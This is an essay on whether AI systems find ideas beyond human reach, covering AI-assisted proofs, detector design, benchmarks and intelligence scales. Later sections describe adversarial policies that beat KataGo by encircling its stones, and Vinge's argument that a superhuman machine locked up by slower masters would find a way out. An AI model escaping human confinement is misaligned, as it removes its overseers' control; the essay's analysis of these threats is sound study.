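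### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn AlphaZero's ideas, not just its moves.

Researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had rated one line of play clearly higher than another. For each line, they recorded the pattern of activity inside the network. They then looked for a feature of these patterns that was consistently stronger in the higher-rated lines, and treated it as a possible concept.

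Many such features would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To check that the concept was new, they compared how well it could be expressed using patterns from AlphaZero's games and using patterns from human games.

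Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that goes beyond what people know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

That conclusion is fair for the concepts they tested. But the filter had removed anything that a weaker network could not learn from examples, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. The grandmasters also only had to solve selected positions, which is easier than noticing mid-game that an unfamiliar idea applies. With only four players, the size of the gain is uncertain too.

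### Detectors with no symmetry

A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam in two and sends the halves down long arms at right angles. Mirrors send the light back, and the beams recombine. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other by much less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes the combined light. Physicists have spent decades working out where to put extra mirrors and how to reduce noise.

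Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for detector designs. They started with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other components with adjustable settings. A mirror set to reflect nothing has no effect, so adjusting the settings also determines which components are used. A simulator calculated how sensitive each arrangement would be. The program then changed all the settings slightly in the direction that improved the result, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and repeated this from many random starting points.

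The program had a score to improve and a simulator that contained the known laws of optics, but no physics papers to draw on. It found dozens of designs that beat the best human ones in simulation. Many looked strange to physicists because they lacked the symmetry that human designers almost always build in.

To find out why the designs worked, the physicists removed components that made no difference and studied what was left. The program had rediscovered several techniques that human designers already used. One design sent the light around an additional ring before it left the detector. Adhikari's group connected this with a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had proposed decades earlier but nobody had tried. Other designs remain only partly explained.

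About ten years earlier, Krenn had written MELVIN, a program to design experiments with entangled photons. It shuffled standard optical components until it found a combination that produced the required quantum state. One of its solutions looked so odd that Krenn suspected a bug. He and his colleagues eventually recognised in it an arrangement that physicists had used in a simpler experiment in the early 1990s. They worked out the general principle and used it to design further experiments by hand.

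In these cases, a very simple process produced strange designs. The programs adjusted settings or tried combinations without the human preference for neatness, which is why people found the results odd. Nobody has yet built one of the new gravitational-wave detectors, so the designs might still fail because of something the simulator leaves out.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only very slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

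Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid. In an ordinary grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 4n/2, or 2n, pairs. A better choice is to shrink the grid so that the unit distance equals √65 grid steps. Since

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²

each point now has 16 neighbours at that distance, which are the moves of 1 and 8 or of 4 and 7, in either order and any direction. That makes about 8n pairs. The number 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, which gives 32 neighbours and about 16n pairs. Larger grids allow still better choices, but the multiplier grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed with him.

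The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large n, where δ is a small fixed positive number. Counting sums of two squares amounts to factorising numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced numbers of this form with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, in which many more combinations have the same length. Number theorists had known about these systems for decades but had not used them to solve this problem.

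Experts admired the result. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had "come close" to its standard, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, found it exciting for its own sake, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). In Physics World, the number theorist Arul Shankar says it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". The economist Sendhil Mullainathan considers it a real conceptual advance, built from ideas already in the literature.

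Shankar and Mullainathan may both be right, because the proof was original in applying tools from number theory to a question in geometry. This also made it quick to learn, since number theorists already knew the tools and geometers already knew the question.

The reason people missed the counterexample is less clear. Some had a strong incentive to look. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* reports that Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised this to $500, and the reputation gained from solving one of his favourite problems would have been worth far more. But few people know both fields well, and anyone who believed the conjecture had little reason to spend years on a counterexample. An AI that has read the literature of both fields can attempt one with little effort. This makes breadth of knowledge the more likely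 explanation, though it doesn't rule out insight.

### Does quantum Yang–Mills theory exist?

*Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) dates the classical form of Yang–Mills theory to 1954. Physicists use the quantum form to describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. They had calculated with it successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time.

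The difficulty comes from combining quantum mechanics with fields. Jaffe and Witten explain in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* that a quantum particle doesn't follow a definite path, because operators that don't commute replace its position and velocity. (Two operators don't commute if the result depends on which comes first.) A field has a value at every point of space, so a quantum theory of it has to handle infinitely many such quantities. Physicists often replace space and time with a grid of separate points, which makes the problem finite. To prove that the theory exists, a mathematician has to show that the answers approach a well-defined limit as the grid gets finer.

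In October 2026, OpenAI used AI to prove the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed the work. They reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

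If a proof omits the sources of its ideas, readers will tend to think it more original than it is. The committee's statement doesn't include the name of the earlier work or how much of the construction came from it, so the proof is not yet good evidence of a new way of thinking. The details the committee does give suggest that the AI extended a human research programme.

The committee also found that the first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. For example, if a theorem required only that some well-behaved quantum field theory exist, a theory in which particles never affect each other would satisfy it. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Here people contributed an understanding of what the theorem was supposed to mean, which a proof checker can't supply.

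### From Stepanov's polynomials to a million lifts

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 comes with the fullest account of how an AI and a mathematician reached a result together. The hypothesis states that, apart from a well-understood set, the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. This means the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never off by much more than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, well below √x, which is a million.

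Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of his letter announcing it. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a setting in the real problem that resembled the toy version. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

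The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. He built a polynomial that has a root at every solution, and made each of these a multiple root. For example, (x − 1)³ has a root of multiplicity 3 at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a root of multiplicity m, the number of solutions N satisfies

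N ≤ D/m

Suppose there are q possible values to try and about half should be solutions. In a typical case, Stepanov's polynomial gives

N ≤ q/2 + C(m + q/m)

where C is a constant. If q is a million, a multiplicity of 10 makes the error term m + q/m equal to 100,010, while a multiplicity of 1,000 brings it down to 2,000. Increasing the multiplicity to 100,000 takes it back up to 100,010. The best choice is m = √q.

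Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Mathematicians recognise a multiple root by taking derivatives, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude proposed a chain of theta lifts as a substitute, with each lift standing in for one unit of multiplicity. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a kind of highly symmetrical function, into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts.

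If X is a trillion, a length of √X means a million lifts, whereas number theorists usually work with only a few. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could be. His question makes sense given Stepanov's formula, where the best multiplicity is also the square root. The length looks natural once someone has taken that comparison seriously enough to try it.

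*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the remaining steps. The chains, together with other tools from modern number theory, put a ceiling on certain weighted sums over the primes. For every small ε, the sums stay below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout a window from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows as far out as anyone likes. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums rise to around x^0.6 at times, and a standard kind of analysis shows that the windows would reveal it. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling is x^0.59, so there can't be such a zero. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2, and a known symmetry of the zeta function then excludes those below it.

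*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well enough to use it. The claimed proof therefore suggests that AI systems reach new results through broad knowledge and by recombining existing ideas, though the million-step chain is the best candidate among the mathematical results for an insight alien to human thinking.

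People had also been trying other approaches. On the same day as Alpöge, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for 12 years without AI. As 张 describes it, Masullo tried to extend a formula that Alain Connes had established in 1998 for finitely many primes at a time. He then measured distances between functions so coarsely that zeros away from the critical line would drop out of the formula. Readers using AI found problems in the draft within hours, and it is far from finished. But its central trick would probably surprise an outsider as much as Claude's does, so an unusual approach does not by itself show that an AI found it.

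### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper that people could read. Independent checkers accepted it within a day or so, but the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. A day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that no human could reasonably claim to understand it.

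The length of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is poor evidence that its ideas are beyond us. Alpöge first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. He also said that he had let the code grow and that most of it was probably unnecessary. A shortened formal proof followed on 25 November.

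Mathematicians have started to learn the argument, with help from AI. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with Claude and two other AI systems. It works through the simplest case in full and reduces the hard part to thirteen statements in traditional language, none of which it proves outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Most physicists also took years to absorb Einstein's theory of gravity.

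De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof has to give people understanding, and that these AI results don't. On their definition, whether Alpöge and Claude have a proof depends on how well people can understand their argument. That reasonably describes what mathematicians want from proofs, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, or whether an AI found a way to establish it that people hadn't.

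### Well-read, fast or alien?

The clearest evidence for greater speed comes from less famous problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months. At three months each, all 23 would take one person almost six years, plus the time needed to become an expert in several fields.

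The number of workers also matters. In September 2026 OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had described his and Alpöge's progress on the same problem. Their work grew out of a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In Bostrom's terms, 10,000 agents working on one problem look more like a collective superintelligence than a quality one, though only for this kind of work.

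Recombination fits the Erdős disproof best, and it also fits much of the Riemann proof. Calling a result a recombination is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Einstein combined a principle about falling bodies with nineteenth-century geometry, and people don't generally think less of general relativity for it. If mathematics had only 1,000 techniques, there would be about 166 million ways to choose three of them. Nearly all would be useless for any given problem, so most of the work is choosing the right three. The ability to do this well is valuable, whether a system tries many combinations quickly or selects promising ones to try.

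Torres contrasts Alpöge's months of work with Claude with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which took a single prompt each. The single-prompt results show that models can often choose an approach without an expert guiding them. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the starting point, so the proof is weaker evidence that Claude could have found the whole approach alone.

The case for alien insight rests mainly on move 37, the unexplained detector designs and the long chain of lifts. In each, the system did something experts would have been unlikely to try. Yet when people studied such results, they often found a known principle used in an unexpected place. This evidence is biased, because people can only describe the ideas they have understood. Some of the remaining detector designs, or parts of the Riemann proof, may depend on ideas nobody has named yet. So far, though,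 the evidence that AI systems find new combinations and search more widely is much stronger than the evidence that they have thoughts people can't have.

The systems could also test their attempts reliably, which made unusual ideas easy to try. AlphaGo and AlphaZero could learn from who won each game, the detector program could test designs in a simulator, and Claude could check proofs in Lean.

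## Is there one scale of intelligence, with Einstein near the top?

AlphaGo beat the best Go players but could not have proved anything about prime numbers, and Krenn's detector program can't play Go. Neither has an obvious place above or below Einstein. Forecasters still often rank machines, animals and people on a single scale, and their predictions then depend on how much of that scale the range of human ability covers.

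### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that most people picture too short a scale of intelligence, running from the village idiot to Einstein, because they deal only with other people in everyday life. He drew a much longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. It continues far to the right, towards imagined minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. He reasoned that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. When he showed the diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

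The spacing matters because people use it to predict when AI will arrive. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that AI takes ten years to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's. Someone who spaces the scale evenly would then expect AI to take ten more years to reach an ordinary person's level and another ten to reach Einstein's. On Yudkowsky's spacing, AI might match an ordinary person one day and Einstein the next. *Plenty of Room Above Us* likewise calls the human level a "minor pit stop".

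Hardly anyone disputes the order of animals on a scale of intelligence, but the distances between them depend on what the scale measures. In the comments on the essay at Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what that mind can accomplish. Evolution took far longer to separate people from chimpanzees than to produce the differences among people, so Einstein and the village idiot are close on a scale of design effort, though they may be far apart on a scale of accomplishment. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and agreed that his picture was less obvious on a scale of accomplishment. He added that accomplishments depend on luck as well as ability, since a copy of Einstein locked in an asylum would achieve much less with the same mind.

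The same numbers can support both pictures, depending on whether we compare ratios or differences. Alexander uses the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of 5 against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). The quotient is a weak guide to intelligence, but any other measure would raise the same problem.

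### Broken rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, disputed the inference that AI will progress quickly because human brains are similar. She argued that people may share one design and still differ greatly in how well each copy works. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. An inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles per hour can't expect the same quick improvement, because that car doesn't contain a rocket.

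Grace suggests that harmful mutations may play the part of the broken fuel tank. A simple model from population genetics shows how this could work. Suppose each child has on average U new mutations that slightly harm the brain, and each mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of children by a fraction s. The average number that people carry settles where new mutations balance the losses, at

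U/s

With made-up values of U = 1 and s = 0.01, the average person would carry 100 harmful mutations. Chance would produce a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so some people would carry 80 and others 120. People would therefore differ in intelligence no matter how hard the brain had been to evolve, and we couldn't infer from those differences how hard it is to design a better one.

This is a good answer to the argument from brain parts. It shows that the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, though it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. Alexander also thinks it doesn't explain why the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still looks immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

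One of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. She thought designers were unlikely to have a good design but only broken copies of it. But something like a broken copy did turn up in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model tripled its score, without being redesigned or retrained, once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, it completed all six.

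### No ladder at all?

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. A calculator excels only at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

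His premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If one mind does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it is ahead however anyone weighs the tasks. The weights matter only when each mind is better at some tasks. A superintelligence would by definition be ahead on almost any weighting, so the idea of superintelligence makes sense without a single scale.

Such one-sided victories would be rare if abilities were unrelated. With ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one randomly chosen mind beats another at all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But abilities are usually related. A language model uses the same network for law and chemistry, and a better network tends to help with both.

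Kelly's stronger argument is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised ones. He notes that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a superintelligence would only have to outperform people, who face trade-offs too, and it could use a calculator for arithmetic as we do.

His view does fit comparisons between the best models, because which one is smarter depends on the tasks chosen. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. A rival index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points behind Fable overall.

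### Forty-nine years for chess

Records of how long machines took to get from a beginner's level to a champion's are a more direct test of Yudkowsky's picture. Chess has the best data because its players have Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, that player should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to about 1957 and rates it at about 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the highest-rated person, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating, although the 1957 rating has no clear source. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match doesn't show which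 player is stronger overall.

These ratings make the human range look wide. The highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. A beginner rated 800 should expect to score about six points in a million games against that player. The best program of 2020 was rated 3558, which implies a score of 98% against the same player. In Elo points, the gap between the beginner and the best player was about three times as wide as the gap between the best player and the best program. Programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range and 47 a year afterwards, so their rate of improvement changed little. These comparisons are rough because computers and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions.

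Other games took decades too. Computers needed more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Image recognition programs, however, took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that his forecast was about general intelligence and that a chess program has none. Recent benchmarks are more relevant to that forecast, because the systems that take them can also do many other things:

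| Test | From | To | Time | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 years | Yes |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Champion, 2017 | Over 30 years | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | 8 months | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No comparable score | 100%, November 2026 | – | Yes |

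### What the new tests measure

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research group that introduced it, wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"). GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem 14 months later. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

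The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors can't explain a score of 5% on the old version, because even if nobody could have scored on any of those 19 problems, a perfect solver would have got 31 of 50, or 62%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version. This access doesn't seem to have helped, since one of its models solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

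FrontierMath has no human baseline. Epoch says only that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Most people would presumably score zero, so models may already have been above the ordinary human level when the test came out. Their rise from 5% to 97.6% is very fast progress, but we can't tell from it when AI entered or left the human range.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of games that each show a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and give no instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline set by people who were also new to the game. People solved every game in testing, while the best AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026.

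By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserved its reasoning between moves. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to results Mowshowitz quotes.

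This is the best support for Yudkowsky's picture so far, since a general system went from far below people to above them within months. But the designers chose games that people could solve and AI systems of the time could not, so scores would start near zero even if the systems were strong elsewhere. The scoring also doesn't count how much a model thinks between moves. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while people solve most of the games in a few minutes.

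The records don't support a fixed width for the human range. AI took half a century to cross it in chess and less than a year in puzzle games, partly because AI now progresses much faster.

### The trick that beats KataGo

A system can also be stronger than every human champion and still lose to an amateur's trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo when it was playing at superhuman strength. They won without playing good Go, mainly by letting KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

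The attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats the best people in ordinary play, and amateurs could easily beat at least some of the attackers. No single rating scale can describe this loop, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats. This is better evidence for Kelly's view than the squirrel example, since it concerns one game with one way of winning.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness survived in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including a network with a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all the defences, mostly with variations on the same trick. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because an attacker can practise against a copy of KataGo any number of times. Nobody can practise that way against a human champion,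 who might have strange weaknesses too.

### Gaps in the machine and gaps in the test

The most important unevenness in AI's abilities in 2026 is that it does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested struggled with open-ended work, and physicists at Yale found something similar. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that agents like those that have solved open mathematics problems made much less progress on open physics problems and fully solved none of them. John Sous, one of the physicists, expects AI to do very well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but is less sure about the earlier stage, when a physicist meets something confusing and has to build a model of it (*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, The News International, 2026).

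Some apparent gaps come from the tests, and the same Yale study has the clearest example. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 32.3% on a physics benchmark called CritPt and 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which suggested that even the best models were poor at physics. For four benchmarks, physicists reviewed 250 questions on which the graders had rejected all of the model's answers. They attributed the rejections as follows:

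| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 95 |
| Real error by the model | 12 |

In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no marks. After the physicists repaired or removed faulty questions, the model scored 87.5% on CritPt and 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

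The study probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. On these four benchmarks the physicists examined only rejected answers, so they would have missed wrong answers that the graders accepted. The before and after scores also cover different sets of questions. The models still made odd mistakes. On one question GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 and should have added them, but in all four attempts it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. A physics student who could find those numbers would be unlikely to make that mistake four times in a row.

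A low score can also mislead when nobody compares it with what people can do. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, on a budget of $300 per problem. That is far below the 97.6% on Tier 4, but mathematicians had solved none of the 68, so by that standard the model did better than any of them.

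### Will the unevenness last?

Many weaknesses of earlier programs have disappeared. Alexander recalls that people could still exploit flaws in chess programs long after Deep Blue's victory. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that draughts programs passed the best people in 1994 and in 2007 reached perfect play, which leaves no weakness to exploit. Go is much too large to solve this way, and flaws in Go programs have persisted through several attempts to fix them.

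People are uneven as well. Yudkowsky notes that a person, with trillions of connections in their brain, needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. We rarely find this gap strange, because we use our own profile as the standard. A mind with a different design will probably always look uneven by that standard, but it doesn't have to remain worse than us at anything. Suppose people score 100 on every task, and an AI scores 50 on its worst task and 1,000 on its best. If all its scores double every year, after two years they will range from 200 to 4,000. The AI will be as uneven as before, but better than people at every task.

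That example assumes that weak abilities improve as fast as strong ones, which current training methods don't guarantee. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Companies have to pay for the data and the checks in each new field, so progress will come first where it is most profitable. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is impressed by the model but expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. When GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, users were already reporting faults in its everyday work, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

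But predictions that AI's weaknesses will last have often been wrong. In the spring of 2026 the Foundation wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce revolutionary ideas were "still well outside our reach". By September a model was adapting to the Foundation's games in fewer moves than most people. It had not produced a revolutionary idea, and no benchmark yet measures whether a model can.

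Most of the known gaps between AI and human ability look temporary. Open-ended judgement is the most likely exception, because developers have no reliable way to score it in training. An AI could surpass Einstein at mathematics years before it matches him at choosing which problems to work on, so a forecast of when AI will reach "Einstein's level" needs to specify the ability.

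## Can people predict a mind that does not think as they do?

A forecast of when AI will surpass Einstein at some ability doesn't predict what the AI would do next. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought nobody could know. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded". Elon University quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

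If that were literally true, nobody would have a reason to build such machines in one way rather than another, because nobody could tell which way would turn out better. But Vinge himself predicted in 1993 that people couldn't confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and argued that the readers would find a way out within a few years of their own time. He predicted the outcome without the steps that lead to it, and Yudkowsky later argued that this is often possible.

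### Who wins, but not how

In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. But he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, you can't predict a single turn, but you can predict where the drive will end, even if you don't know where in the city it starts.

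In chess, predicting that a much stronger player will win is far easier than predicting that player's moves. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should expect to score about 0.91 points per game, which means winning ten games out of eleven if there are no draws. At that rate, the weaker player has about a one in 12,000 chance of winning a ten-game match. Someone with a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would guess all 40 moves of a game correctly about once in a trillion games.

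Arbital explains that a better player's moves are hard to foresee because anyone who could always predict them could play equally well by making the same moves. The programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves in order to make it better than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that they have no machine to help them, which matters because anyone with a copy of the program can run it to see its next move. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Yudkowsky could accept this because he is predicting results rather than specific actions.

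The distinction affects how a spectator should react to a surprising move. Suppose the spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to do much better over a whole game. If Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought unlikely, it is probably better than any move the spectator had noticed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The commentators who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake were treating AlphaGo a little like RandomBlue, although it had already beaten Lee Sedol in the first game.

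### A known goal and a known skill

This method works only if the observer knows what the agent is trying to do and how good it is at it. A grandmaster who is letting a child win will lose, even with a much higher rating. The airport passenger has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Deep Blue's goal was easy to know because its programmers wrote it in. Nobody writes a goal into a language model that way, so people have to infer its goals from its training and behaviour.

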